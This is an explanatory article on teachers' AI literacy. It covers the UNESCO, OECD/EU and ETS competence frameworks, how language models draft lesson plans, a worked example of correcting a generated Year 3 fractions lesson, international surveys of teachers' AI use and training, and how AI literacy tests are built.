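# Teachers' AI literacy and the adaptation of AI-generated materials to local curricula and student needs

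## Teacher AI literacy and the task of adapting a generated lesson

Teachers' AI literacy is the knowledge and skill teachers need to understand artificial intelligence tools, use them for teaching, judge their output and recognise their risks. Interest in it spread among education ministries and researchers after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images or other content in response to a written request, called a prompt. A teacher can use a one-sentence prompt to get a lesson plan, a worksheet and a test with answers in under a minute.

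The draft then has to fit a particular class and a curriculum, which is what an education authority or school says students must learn, and in what order. Adaptation means the changes a teacher makes so that it fits. Teachers adapted textbooks and borrowed worksheets long before AI, but an editor, and in many countries a ministry, has usually approved a textbook before it reaches them, while the teacher is the first person to read a generated lesson.

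### What AI literacy consists of

Researchers have not settled on one definition of AI literacy. Memarian and Doleck (2026), in *From Digital Literacy to AI Literacy*, screened 516 studies and kept 72. They examined the conceptions of AI literacy in those studies using the cognitive, technical and social-emotional dimensions from older work on digital literacy. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* lists the lack of a shared definition among the obstacles schools face.

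Five parts of AI literacy are worth distinguishing when teachers adapt lessons. The first is knowing how the tools work, for instance that a chatbot can produce a convincing reference to a book that does not exist. The second is using the tools, which includes writing a prompt and following it up if the answer is not good enough. The third is judging the output and deciding whether to keep, change or discard it. The fourth is applying AI to a particular subject and age group. This takes a teacher's expertise, for example to tell whether a generated comparison of electric current with flowing water will help twelve-year-olds or mislead them. The fifth is ethics, which covers students' personal data, bias in the material and honesty about who wrote it.

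A person can be strong in one of these parts and weak in another. A history teacher who has never thought about how engineers train a language model may immediately spot a false date in a worksheet on the Ottoman Empire that someone who can explain the training might miss.

The main competence frameworks are organised differently. The framework for teachers that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published in 2024 has five aspects, each at three levels (acquire, deepen, create), for a total of fifteen blocks. *AI Competencies for Teaching* (Ober, Tenison and colleagues, 2026) examined this edition in August 2026 for the American testing organisation ETS.

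The framework from the European Commission and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has changed more recently. A draft of May 2025 contained 22 competences. The final text, the OECD / European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), appeared on 18 June 2026 with 19, so a training course that still lists 22 is based on the draft. According to a launch announcement with the same title (Rowe, 2026), more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft. They wanted something teachers could use in existing subjects, so the final version describes each competence at basic, intermediate and advanced levels, with classroom examples. It is still a framework for learners, which the European Commission recommends to teachers as a guide to what their students should learn. It does not set out how a teacher should plan or adapt a lesson.

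Ober and colleagues address teachers directly. They treat AI literacy as a foundation and use the term "AI competencies for teaching" only for applying that literacy in professional decisions, including the decision not to use AI in a lesson. On that view, how often a teacher uses a chatbot is a poor measure of competence. Their six domains overlap with the five parts as follows.

| Part of AI literacy | UNESCO, 2024 | OECD / European Union, 2026 | Ober and colleagues, 2026 |
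|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing how the tools work | AI foundations and applications | Engage with AI | AI content knowledge; AI technological knowledge |
| Using them | AI foundations and applications | Create with AI; Manage AI | AI technological knowledge, which includes refining prompts |
| Judging output | No separate aspect | A competence within Engage with AI: accept, revise or reject | AI technological knowledge; professional judgement and agency |
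| Applying them to a subject and age group | AI pedagogy | Outside its scope | AI pedagogical knowledge |
| Ethics | Human-centred mindset; ethics of AI | Spread through all four domains | Ethical awareness |
| Other content | AI for professional learning | Shape AI | Openness to continuous learning |

Where to place ethics is mostly a matter of design, but the treatment of subject knowledge is a more serious difficulty. None of the six domains in the ETS scheme is knowledge of a school subject such as mathematics or history, and "AI content knowledge" means knowledge about AI, such as how developers train a system. In one of the report's examples, a teacher checks that a generated simulation represents the principles of the discipline correctly. Ober and colleagues label this check with three AI domains, although a physics teacher would mainly need physics for it. They do presuppose subject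 knowledge, because they attach the domains to established teaching practices, one of which is mastery of lesson content. They also call the connections among their domains tentative.

An older model makes the distinction explicit. In 2006 the education researchers Punya Mishra and Matthew Koehler described good teaching with technology as a blend of technological, pedagogical and content knowledge (TPACK). Later versions for AI add ethics (Celik, 2023) or collaboration between teacher and machine (Chiu, 2025). In 2023 Kim and Kwon surveyed 67 Korean primary teachers and interviewed 13 about which competencies they needed. Ober and colleagues report that most of the 22 answers fitted the TPACK categories. The sample was small, and the study recorded what teachers thought they needed, which may differ from what improves their lessons.

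The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council conclusions on teachers in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) define teachers' AI literacy as knowledge of and skill in AI tools, together with critical thinking and media literacy. They also ask for professional development, an understanding of who controls the data, a policy that protects teachers' autonomy, and working conditions that include help from educational technologists. The conclusions, which the Council approved on 11 May 2026, call on the Commission to finish updating DigCompEdu, the EU's framework for educators' digital competence, to take account of AI.

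### How a language model drafts a lesson

ChatGPT writes using a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its developers first train the model on a very large body of text. They then tune it on sample answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better, so that it responds helpfully to requests.

When a teacher sends a prompt, the tool joins it to the maker's standing instructions, any attached files and the earlier conversation. The model splits all this into short pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every token that might follow. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, until the lesson is complete. For a lesson made of tokens *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on, the probability of the whole is

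P(lesson | prompt) = P(*w*₁ | prompt) × P(*w*₂ | prompt, *w*₁) × P(*w*₃ | prompt, *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Headings such as "objective" and "starter activity" appear because they are very probable in a text that begins as a lesson plan. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning or search the web before they answer, which can catch errors. But the equation has no term for agreement with a syllabus, so the syllabus affects the result only if its wording was in the training text or is in the conversation.

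The same notation explains why a bare prompt tends to produce a generic lesson. "Write a lesson on adding fractions" leaves out the country, the age of the students and everything they did last week. Taken over all the kinds of class that the words might refer to,

P(lesson | prompt) = Σ P(class | prompt) × P(lesson | prompt, class).

This identity from probability theory shows where the draft comes from, although the model need not calculate it in those steps. Kinds of classroom that are common in the training text carry the most weight, and a class in rural Malawi or a small Swiss canton carries very little. A more capable model will write a better lesson for the typical classroom, but it still has no information about an untypical one unless somebody supplies it.

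Tuning can narrow the range further. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) uses the term "mode collapse" for a model's tendency to concentrate its output on the dominant patterns in its training data and to drop or distort the rest. One proposed cause is typicality bias. People who compare answers tend to prefer the familiar one, and tuning then rewards it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which, after tuning, between 40 and 79 per cent of the questions in the TruthfulQA test drew answers that all had the same meaning. Those questions are about facts that people often get wrong, so some of that agreement is desirable. Open-ended requests are closer to lesson planning. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 26,000 of them from real users and found that a single model repeated itself and, even more markedly, that different models gave similar answers.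 A teacher who finds a draft bland may therefore gain little by giving another chatbot the same prompt.

None of this research examined lesson plans, and sameness is not always a fault. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) notes evidence that tuned models can do better than untuned ones when outputs are judged on quality as well as variety. A conventional fractions lesson that works is better than an original one that confuses the class. Audits of generated lessons, discussed later, measure their faults directly.

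The OECD / European Union framework mentions context, specificity and constraints as features that can make a prompt more effective, and places this at its basic level. However, teachers can only supply context they have. Knowledge of AI includes knowing that a prompt should state the students' prior learning, but teachers find out what their students have learned by teaching them.

Retrieval supplies some of the missing context automatically. A developer or school stores documents, such as a curriculum or a bank of approved lessons, as short passages. When a prompt arrives, the tool searches for the passages that best match it and adds them to the prompt before the model writes its answer. The model does not change, but its input now includes the wording of the curriculum, and the teacher can open the stored passage and compare it with the answer.

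The search can still return the wrong passage. In England's national curriculum, the Year 3 and Year 4 statements on adding fractions are identical except that the Year 3 one ends with "within one whole", so a search by similarity of meaning could easily confuse them. The curriculum documents also contain nothing about the pupils in a particular class.

### What a lesson has to fit

The broadest requirement is the national or regional standard, a single curriculum statement of what students should know or do at a given age. A draft can be mathematically correct and still fail to meet the standard, by teaching the topic two years early or using a method that the curriculum introduces later.

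Each school has its own sequence within the standard. One school may teach fractions in November and another, under the same curriculum, in May, and a lesson that relies on equivalent fractions works only in a school that has already taught them. Textbooks and examinations add their own conventions of notation, diagrams and question format. Where a ministry approves a single textbook, that textbook may determine daily teaching more closely than the standard does. The OECD / European Union framework includes a beginners' activity on such differences, in which learners compare an AI tool's solution to a mathematics problem with the process their teacher introduced.

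Teachers also adapt the lesson to the class, with its prior knowledge, reading levels, home languages, disabilities and local surroundings. They often do this through differentiation, making versions of a task for students who differ in attainment, language or disability. Ober and colleagues describe an invented American school of about 400 students, of whom roughly 30 per cent are learning English and 15 per cent have individual education programmes. Its sixth-grade teachers notice that students divide fractions by rote. Two years later, their colleagues trace mistakes in calculating the slope of a line back to weak subtraction of fractions. The teachers find this information, which no standard contains, by comparing notes.

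The standard is public, so the model's training data may well include it. The school's sequence is probably in a shared folder, and much of what matters about the class is in the teacher's memory or in records that the teacher should not upload. Information is therefore easiest to retrieve when it is least specific to the class.

### One activity, corrected layer by layer

England's 2013 mathematics curriculum requires children in Year 3, aged seven and eight, to "add and subtract fractions with the same denominator within one whole", such as 5/7 + 1/7 = 6/7. In Year 5 they add and subtract fractions where one denominator (the bottom number) is a multiple of the other, and in Year 6 they move on to other unlike denominators.

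Suppose a teacher types "Write a lesson on adding fractions for Year 3" and receives an activity named "Pizza Party". Children add 1/2 and 1/4 of a pizza by turning the half into two quarters, then work out 3/4 + 3/4. The worksheet has four-sentence word problems, including one about American quarters and dimes, and a red and green diagram. At the top is a statement that the lesson "fully aligns with the National Curriculum".

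| Layer | Fault in the draft | Correction | Knowledge the correction needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of alignment | The model generated the claim like any other sentence | Ignore it and open the published curriculum | AI |
| National standard | Unlike denominators, and a total above one whole | Use 2/5 + 1/5 and 5/7 + 1/7 | Subject and curriculum |
| School sequence | Relies on equivalent fractions, which this school teaches next term | Begin with counting in fifths, which the class did last week | Subject and school plan |
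| Textbook and exam | Only circles and stories | Use the textbook's bar diagrams and add plain calculations like those in the national test at age eleven | Subject, textbook and test |
| Prior knowledge | Ignores a mistake several children make: 2/5 + 1/5 = 3/10 | Have them draw both amounts and see that 3/10 is less than the 2/5 they began with | Subject and students |
| Reading and language | Long problems; "fifth" without explanation | Use one-sentence problems and contrast a fifth of a bar with fifth place in a race | Students |
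| Disability | Red and green shading, which one child cannot tell apart | Use stripes and dots | Students |
| Local references | American coins | Use a length of ribbon or a local running track | Students and locality |

Checking the claim of alignment is the only correction that calls for knowledge of AI alone. This knowledge is more useful before and between the corrections. A teacher who expects a model to favour what is common in its training text will watch for American assumptions in English-language lessons, such as confusing Year 3 with the American third grade, where children are a year older. The teacher will also paste the standard into the prompt, which may remove the unlike denominators at once. After asking for new numbers, the teacher will recalculate the answer key, because the model can revise a question but keep the old answer. When asking for stripes and dots, the teacher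 will mention colour vision but leave out the child's name.

A teacher who has taken a good course on AI but has never taught seven-year-olds will probably get the standard in this draft right, by pasting it in, but could easily overlook the mistake that leads to 3/10, since nothing in the draft points to it. A teacher who has taught Year 3 for fifteen years but knows almost nothing about language models can repair every fault in the worksheet by hand, although the repairs may take longer than writing a new one. This teacher might also type a child's name and diagnosis into a commercial chatbot along the way. The first teacher would score higher on a test of AI concepts, but reviewers might well prefer the second teacher's finished worksheet.

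## Surveys of teachers' AI use, skills and training

Surveys ask teachers whether they use AI, what they use it for and whether anyone has trained them. They rely on self-report: teachers describe their own habits and rate their own skill, and researchers do not look at finished worksheets. The answers give a fair idea of how far AI has spread through schools, a rougher idea of who has had training, and only hints about how well teachers adapt what the tools produce.

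### TALIS 2024

The largest source is the Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS), which the OECD ran in 2024. According to *Results from TALIS 2024*, 280,000 educators from 55 education systems took part. Most systems are whole countries, but a few, such as Shanghai, are parts of one. They include Morocco, South Africa, Uzbekistan and Viet Nam, but few poor countries. The main results are for lower secondary teachers, whose students are mostly in their early teens.

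On average across the OECD, 36 per cent of these teachers had used AI in their work during the previous year. The share was about 75 per cent in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and below 20 per cent in France and Japan, according to the OECD's *Teaching for today's world*. The OECD's country notes give figures of 14 per cent for France and 55 per cent for Chile. *Using Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the same data by Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, gives an OECD average of 41 per cent. It does not explain the difference, but it may average a different set of systems.

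Part of the gap between countries could come from differences in the software their schools use. TALIS defines AI as the capacity of computers to do tasks traditionally associated with human intelligence, which includes speech recognition and the analysis of student data as well as chatbots. Singapore's education ministry has built several such features into its national learning platform, including one that recommends exercises based on a student's earlier answers. A Singaporean teacher who uses that feature but has never asked a chatbot for a lesson plan could truthfully report using AI.

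Among teachers who used AI, 68 per cent used it to learn about or summarise a topic and 64 per cent to generate lesson plans or activities. Only about a quarter used it to assess students' work or to review data on their performance. Since 36 per cent of lower secondary teachers used AI, multiplying the two shares implies that roughly 23 per cent of all lower secondary teachers had generated a lesson plan or activity with it. The same calculation gives 37 per cent for Chile and 7 per cent for France.

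TALIS also collected opinions about AI from all teachers in the sample, including those who had never used it. Education International reports that 52 per cent thought AI could help teachers adapt learning materials to students of different abilities, and that 66 per cent thought it makes inappropriate or incorrect recommendations. At least 18 per cent must therefore hold both views, which are compatible, since a teacher can expect a chatbot to produce a usable easier version of a text and also to get a date wrong. Countries differed more on whether AI helps teachers create or improve lesson plans. Agreement was 91 per cent in Viet Nam and 87 per cent in the United Arab Emirates, but 31 per cent in Denmark and Finland and 18 per cent in France.

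Fifteen systems also surveyed primary teachers, who were generally less likely to use AI than their lower secondary colleagues. In Australia the gap was 19 percentage points. But in nearly half of these systems, primary teachers who used AI were more likely than lower secondary users to adjust the difficulty of a lesson with it, or to use it to support students with special educational needs. The difference on special needs reached 36 percentage points in France. A primary teacher who has the same class all day probably has more reason to make three versions of a worksheet than a physics teacher who sees a class twice a week.

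### The three in four who lack the skills

According to the OECD's French note on TALIS, 75 per cent of teachers who had not used AI in their teaching in the 12 months before the survey reported that they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach using AI, on average across the OECD. The question went to that group, but the finding is often quoted as three in four teachers, and *Teaching for today's world* also words it this way.

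To turn this into a share of all teachers, multiply it by the share who had not used AI:

0.64 × 0.75 = 0.48

About half of all lower secondary teachers did not use AI and said they lacked the skills to do so. The share varies widely by country. In France, 86 per cent of teachers were non-users and 79 per cent of those said they lacked the skills, which is 68 per cent of all teachers. In Chile, 45 per cent were non-users and 66 per cent of those said they lacked the skills, which is 30 per cent of all teachers.

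The 48 per cent is approximate, partly for an arithmetical reason. OECD averages are averages over countries, and the average of a product is not in general the product of the averages. If *n* is a country's share of non-users and *k* is the share of those non-users who say they lack the skills, then

average of (*n* × *k*) = (average of *n*) × (average of *k*) + covariance of *n* and *k*.

The covariance is positive if non-users tend to feel less prepared in countries with more non-users. France and Chile fit that pattern. For these two countries alone, the product of the averages is 47.5 per cent and the true average is 48.8 per cent, so the correction is small. The choice of figure for AI use matters more, since using Education International's 41 per cent lowers the estimate to 44 per cent.

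A larger uncertainty is that TALIS did not ask teachers who had used AI whether they had the skills to teach with it. Even someone who had used a chatbot once to summarise an article counted as a user. The share of all teachers who lacked the skills could therefore be anywhere from 48 per cent, if every user had them, to 84 per cent, if no user did. Neither extreme is plausible, and the data do not show where between them the true figure is.

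Non-users could give more than one reason for not using AI. Some 75 per cent said they lacked the skills, 48 per cent thought that AI should not be used in teaching, 37 per cent said their schools lacked the infrastructure, and 33 per cent felt overwhelmed by new technology. About one in ten said their school did not allow it. At least 27 per cent of non-users (75 minus 48) therefore said they lacked the skills and did not object to AI in teaching. Education International infers that many non-users want to use AI and do not know how, but teachers who do not object to AI do not necessarily want to use it.

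Reluctance is a bigger barrier in some places. The University of Illinois' statewide survey, *How are Illinois Teachers Using AI?*, found that 32 per cent of teachers never used AI in the classroom. Their most common reason (44 per cent) was the belief that it does not belong in education, which training in how to write prompts would do little to address.

In TALIS, an average of 38 per cent of teachers said that AI had been part of their professional learning in the past year, with a high of almost 76 per cent in Singapore and only 9 per cent in France. Teachers who had received such training were much more likely to use AI, which Education International takes as a sign that teachers are not using it on their own. In France, however, 14 per cent of teachers used AI and only 9 per cent had recent training in it, so at least 5 in every 14 users had no recent training. Teachers who already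 like the tools are also more likely to sign up for a course, which could explain some of the link between training and use.

Using AI does not seem to make teachers feel that they have learned enough, either. In Chile, 41 per cent of teachers reported a high need for training in AI skills, more than for any other subject on the list. In France, where the level of AI use was a quarter of Chile's, 24 per cent did. The most common obstacle to professional learning of any kind was cost in Chile (80 per cent) and lack of time in France (71 per cent).

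### Use and training in the United States

TALIS is a single snapshot from 2024, and the best data on change over time are American. The research centre of *Education Week*, a trade newspaper for US schools, has repeatedly asked teachers how much they use AI. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the share who used it "a little", "some" or "a lot" was 34 per cent in 2023, 32 per cent in 2024 and 61 per cent in 2025. A later article, *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026), dates the first figure to December 2023 and the last to July 2025, so nearly all the growth took place within about a year and a half.

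*Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that educators' use of AI had stopped growing and had held steady over the past year. Gallup polls are consistent with this. In April 2025, according to the Walton Family Foundation (2025), which commissions the polls, 32 per cent of teachers used AI at least weekly, 28 per cent used it less often and 40 per cent did not use it at all. Eighteen months later, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) put the share of educators who had used AI in the last year at 59 per cent, almost the same as the 60 per cent of teachers who used it in the earlier poll.

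Training kept growing for at least part of that time. Langreo (2025), in *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast*, reports that in 2023 only 13 per cent of teachers had received any training on AI. Heubeck (2026), in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*, continues the series with the share of teachers who had received no training and the amount the others had received.

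| EdWeek Research Center survey | No training | One session only | Several sessions | Ongoing training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Almost 60% | – | – | – |
| Autumn 2025 | 50% | About 31% | 14% | 5% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 42% | About 27% | 22% | 9% |

The single-session column is 100 minus the other columns. It matches what Pat Yongpradit of the non-profit Code.org told Langreo in 2025, that a third of teachers had been to just one session, which "could've been really basic". By the winter of 2025–26, a majority of American teachers had had some training, but fewer than a third had been to more than one session. The samples are modest. The centre's survey of February and March 2026 had 651 teachers, and a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points. That margin is small enough to trust the fall from almost 60 to 42 per cent, but too large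 to read much into a change of two or three points.

The share of teachers with AI training rose from half to well over half while the share using AI stayed about the same, which is somewhat at odds with the expectation that training brings in new users. One explanation is that a course would not persuade most of the remaining non-users. In 2025, 21 per cent of teachers said they had never used AI and did not plan to, and in early 2026, 13 per cent were not at all eager to learn about integrating it into their teaching and another 24 per cent were only slightly eager. Training may also change what existing users do with AI, which a question about whether they use it at all would not capture. Evaluations of training examine more closely what teachers find lacking in the courses.

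Newly qualified teachers may start with more AI training than earlier teachers did. Klein (2026), in *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education*, reports that most American teacher education programmes now offer at least some instruction on AI. But even if they all did, most teachers now in American schools would have qualified before that instruction began.

Training is different from guidance, which for Gallup means what school administrators tell teachers about how to use AI. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Malek Ash and Senseman, describes a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public school teachers, conducted between 9 February and 2 March 2026. Gallup asked what guidance teachers had for each of ten tasks, such as preparing lessons and marking. Only 18 per cent had formal guidance, such as a written policy, on at least one of them. Another 48 per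 cent had only informal guidance, such as a conversation in the corridor, and 34 per cent had none.

Just under half of teachers had no guidance on using AI to modify materials to meet students' needs, the task closest to adaptation, according to K-12 Dive, a news site for school administrators. Of those with guidance, 58 per cent said it encouraged them to use AI for this, which means that roughly three in ten of all teachers have been encouraged by their school to adapt materials with AI. Hardly any schools discourage it. Encouragement is less common for work done directly with students, with 35 per cent of teachers who had guidance on using AI for tutoring or one-to-one instruction saying that it encouraged them.

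### England at the end of 2025

Two large surveys of teachers in England, conducted in almost the same weeks, show how much the results depend on the question. The Department for Education's *School and college voice*, an official survey published in 2026, drew its sample at random from the government's records of school staff. Between 2 and 15 December 2025, 494 primary and 497 secondary teachers replied. Of these, 82 per cent of the primary teachers and 78 per cent of the secondary teachers had used generative AI in their job at some point. Most users had created resources with it. Fifty-three per cent of primary users and 47 per cent of secondary users said they had used it for "adapting materials according to the needs of individual students", which is about 43 per cent of all primary teachers and 37 per cent of all secondary teachers.

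Teachers who had never used it most often said that they did not know enough about how they could use it in their role. This was the answer of 61 per cent in primary schools and 47 per cent in secondary schools, based on only 91 and 108 people. They make up about one in ten of all teachers, far below the 48 per cent from TALIS, but the two figures are hardly comparable because TALIS asked a different question, a year or more earlier, in other countries. The share can also be expected to fall because teachers who try a chatbot even once are no longer asked the question, whether or not they have learned anything.

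The other survey comes from Teacher Tapp, an app that asks a panel of teachers three questions a day. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026) reports answers from roughly 8,000 to 10,000 of them in November and December 2025. Only 12 per cent had never used AI for schoolwork, and 54 per cent of those who had used it did so for lesson planning. But 14 per cent of teachers had used AI to plan the most recent lesson they had planned, 13 per cent for part of the lesson and 1 per cent for all of it.

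That last result is one of the most useful in any of these surveys because it concerns one particular lesson, so teachers had little room to generalise. Nearly nine in ten English teachers are now familiar with AI, but most of their lesson plans don't involve it. When they do use it, they almost always combine its output with something else. This could mean that they carefully revised an AI draft, but it could equally mean that they wrote the lesson themselves and had a chatbot make the quiz at the end.

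The two English surveys seem to disagree about why some teachers don't use AI, but both may be right. Only 19 per cent of Teacher Tapp's non-users lacked confidence in learning how to use AI, while 56 per cent doubted the reliability of the information and 35 per cent thought AI would save no time because they would have to check what it produced. Wespieser concludes that professional concerns hold them back more than lack of confidence does. However, teachers who don't know how AI could help in their job may still be confident that they could learn to use it.

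The surveys also differ on marking, and this discrepancy is harder to explain. Wespieser reports that 46 per cent of users mark with AI. In the Department for Education's survey, 8 per cent of primary users and 34 per cent of secondary users chose an option that covered marking, assessments and plagiarism checks, though a broader option should attract more people. Perhaps teachers read "marking" differently when it appeared in a different list. Whatever the cause, a ten-point difference between surveys on a particular task does not mean much.

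Teachers' enthusiasm for AI may have peaked. Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours* (2026) covers a survey for Bett, an education technology trade show, in which 47 per cent of teachers expected to use AI more over the coming year, down from 68 per cent a year earlier. In the same survey, 41 per cent had received no AI training from their school.

### Richer and poorer schools

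National averages hide differences between schools, which mostly favour better-off schools. The clearest English evidence comes from a comparison of private and state schools. *Artificial advantage?* (Latham and Montacute, 2025), a brief for the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, found that 45 per cent of private school teachers had had formal training in AI, against 21 per cent of state school teachers. For informal training, the figures were 77 and 45 per cent. The gap in use was smaller, with 8 per cent of private school teachers and 17 per cent of state school teachers not using AI.

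For *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, Kaufman, Woo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND surveyed 9,126 teachers of English, mathematics and science and 3,631 principals in the spring of 2024. A quarter of the teachers had used AI to plan or teach that school year. Use was lower in schools with more poverty, which RAND measures by the share of students who qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. The gap in guidance reported by principals was wider. In the schools with the least poverty, 25 per cent of principals said that their school or district had provided some guidance on AI, compared with 13 per cent in the schools with the most poverty.

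Kaufman and colleagues also cite an earlier RAND survey of district superintendents, from autumn 2023. Suburban districts, low-poverty districts and districts with more white students were somewhat more likely to have already trained teachers on AI or to plan to do so that school year. This gap may have narrowed since then as training has spread. In 2026, Malek Ash and Senseman found that teachers in higher-income schools were somewhat more likely to receive guidance on AI, particularly on preparing lessons and on creating or modifying materials. Most of this extra guidance was informal.

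RAND found that between 2015 and 2017, teachers' use of lesson-sharing websites such as Teachers Pay Teachers, where they buy and sell worksheets, rose most in schools with many poor students, English learners or students with disabilities. The researchers suspected that these teachers had nobody to help them differentiate their lessons and went online for materials instead. The same need still exists, but in 2024 AI use was lower in poorer schools. The pattern may have reversed because getting a usable worksheet from a chatbot takes some knowledge that buying one does not. Kaufman and colleagues' data cannot confirm this explanation because they cover who used AI but not why others did not.

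The same survey found that 76 per cent of teachers in Singapore had recent AI training, compared with 9 per cent in France. Both countries are rich, so national wealth alone does not explain access. In France, half of the teachers who did not use AI said that their schools lacked the infrastructure for it. In Chile, which is less rich, 47 per cent of non-users said the same, but the share of teachers who used AI was four times as large as in France.

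### Why the figures differ and what they leave out

Published estimates of the share of teachers who use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, and the most prominent are not always the most carefully produced. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) describes a poll of 11,500 people around the world by TPT, the company behind Teachers Pay Teachers. The 80 per cent includes the 22 per cent of respondents who had tried AI only once or twice, and without them the figure is 58 per cent. Nearly a fifth of the respondents were administrators or support staff.

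| Source | Fieldwork | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues | Spring 2024 | US teachers of English, maths and science | Chatbots, adaptive learning systems or virtual assistants, for planning or teaching that school year | 25% |
| OECD | 2024 | Lower secondary teachers, OECD average | AI of any kind in the past year | 36% |
| Langreo | July 2025 | US teachers | "A little" or more | 61% |
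| Latham and Montacute | Published July 2025 | Teachers in England | AI tools in the past month | 62% |
| Department for Education | December 2025 | Teachers in England | Generative AI, ever, as a teacher | 82% primary, 78% secondary |
| Wespieser | November–December 2025 | Teachers in England | AI for schoolwork, ever | 88% |
| THE Journal | Published 2026 | School staff worldwide | Generative AI, including once or twice | 80% |

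The date of the fieldwork and the period teachers were asked about appear to affect the figures more than how broadly a survey defines AI. RAND explicitly counted virtual assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and still reported the lowest figure in the table, while the Department for Education counted only generative AI and reported a figure near the top. The definitions do, however, make it harder to tell what teachers were doing. Jessica Garner of ISTE+ASCD, an American organisation that trains teachers, asked Langreo what "a little" or "a lot" of use looks like in practice, and the survey results don't show this. The surveys may also miss some use, because companies such as Google, Microsoft and Canva have added generative AI to software that teachers were already using.

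French and Japanese teachers who took part in TALIS described tools from 2024 or earlier, and the models available in late 2026 are much more capable. A complaint from 2024 that AI gives incorrect recommendations may be out of date, or it may now apply to different errors. The figures for Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam are just as old, and trends in the United States and England suggest that use has since risen a great deal in many countries.

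Teachers' confidence is a poor measure of their skill. The OECD warns that TALIS relies solely on self-reports, which social and cultural context may shape. If modesty is more customary in Japan than in the United Arab Emirates, some of the difference between their teachers' answers is unrelated to AI. People who know little about a subject may also be unaware of how much they don't know. Only a test with right and wrong answers can show how closely teachers' self-ratings match their knowledge.

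The largest omission in these surveys is how teachers adapt what AI generates. The Department for Education and the OECD asked about using AI to adapt a text or a task, but not whether teachers compare the output with the curriculum, which errors they catch, or how much they rewrite. A teacher who ticks "adapting materials" may have spent an hour fitting a generated lesson to a class of new arrivals, or may have asked for an easier version of a text and handed it out unread.

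## Tests of what teachers know about AI

An objective test scores each answer as right or wrong, so two teachers who know the same things should get the same mark however confident they are. Such tests are fairly new in this field. Lintner's 2024 systematic review found thirteen self-report questionnaires on AI literacy and only three performance tests. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) added one for generative AI, the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test, in *GLAT*. They wrote it for students in higher education, but they describe every step of its development, so it is a good example of how researchers build a test.

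### How researchers build and check a test

Jin and colleagues based their test on a blueprint of 25 concepts, which two researchers identified by reading 19 documents, including journal articles, UNESCO reports and material from AI companies. The concepts fall into four groups: knowing and understanding AI, using it, evaluating and creating with it, and ethics. The team then wrote 25 multiple-choice questions, with wrong options that reflect common misconceptions, and specialists in AI, educational psychology and testing reviewed the questions.

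The table shows one shortened question of each type. The question on applying a tool comes from a test for schoolteachers in *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The others come from GLAT, and the percentages are for the 200 students who tried it out.

| Type | Question | Best answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| How models work | What best describes a large language model? | It predicts the next word from the words before it | 27% |
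| Applying a tool | Which classroom task about a video game suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot choose less probable words more often? | Brainstorming new character designs, not describing the game's maps | – |
| Judging output | An AI summary of a research paper links screen time to children's attention spans. What do you do next? | Check the summary against the paper | 72% |
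| Ethics | Does sending personal information to an online AI tool raise few privacy concerns? | No, because the tool may train on the information and reproduce it | 60% |

On the first question, the students did barely better than random guessing among the four options. The ethics question is an example of how hard it is to write an answer that is right in every case. The caution in its best answer is sensible, but the reason given is wrong for some schools, whose contracts forbid the company to train on their data.

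The researchers used the trial with 200 students to remove poor questions. They calculated each question's difficulty (the share of people who answer it correctly) and its discrimination (how much better strong test-takers do on it than weak ones). They dropped the five questions with a discrimination below 0.3, which left 20.

Another 355 students then took the test. Jin and colleagues analysed their answers with item response theory, which places people's ability and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. In the version that fitted best,

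P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the person's ability, *b* the question's difficulty and *a* its discrimination. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 2, someone one unit below that level has a 12 per cent chance and someone one unit above it has an 88 per cent chance. If *a* is only 0.2, the chances are 45 and 55 per cent, and the answer reveals almost nothing about the person. GLAT is most precise for people somewhat below average and less good at separating the strongest. Its reliability, meaning how consistently the questions rank the same people, was 0.80, above the customary minimum of 0.7.

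The researchers also tested whether GLAT scores predict performance on a task, since a reliable test can still measure something useless. They asked 83 students with medical, healthcare or nursing backgrounds to interpret charts of nurses' teamwork, first alone and then with a chatbot. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did about 0.22 standard deviations better with the chatbot, after controlling for unaided performance, chart-reading skill and self-rated skill with ChatGPT. The estimate for self-rated skill was slightly negative and not statistically significant. The estimate for chart-reading skill was 0.32, so knowing the subject of the task seems to have mattered at least as much as knowing about AI. For a teacher adapting a lesson, the equivalent of chart-reading skill would presumably be knowledge of the subject and the class.

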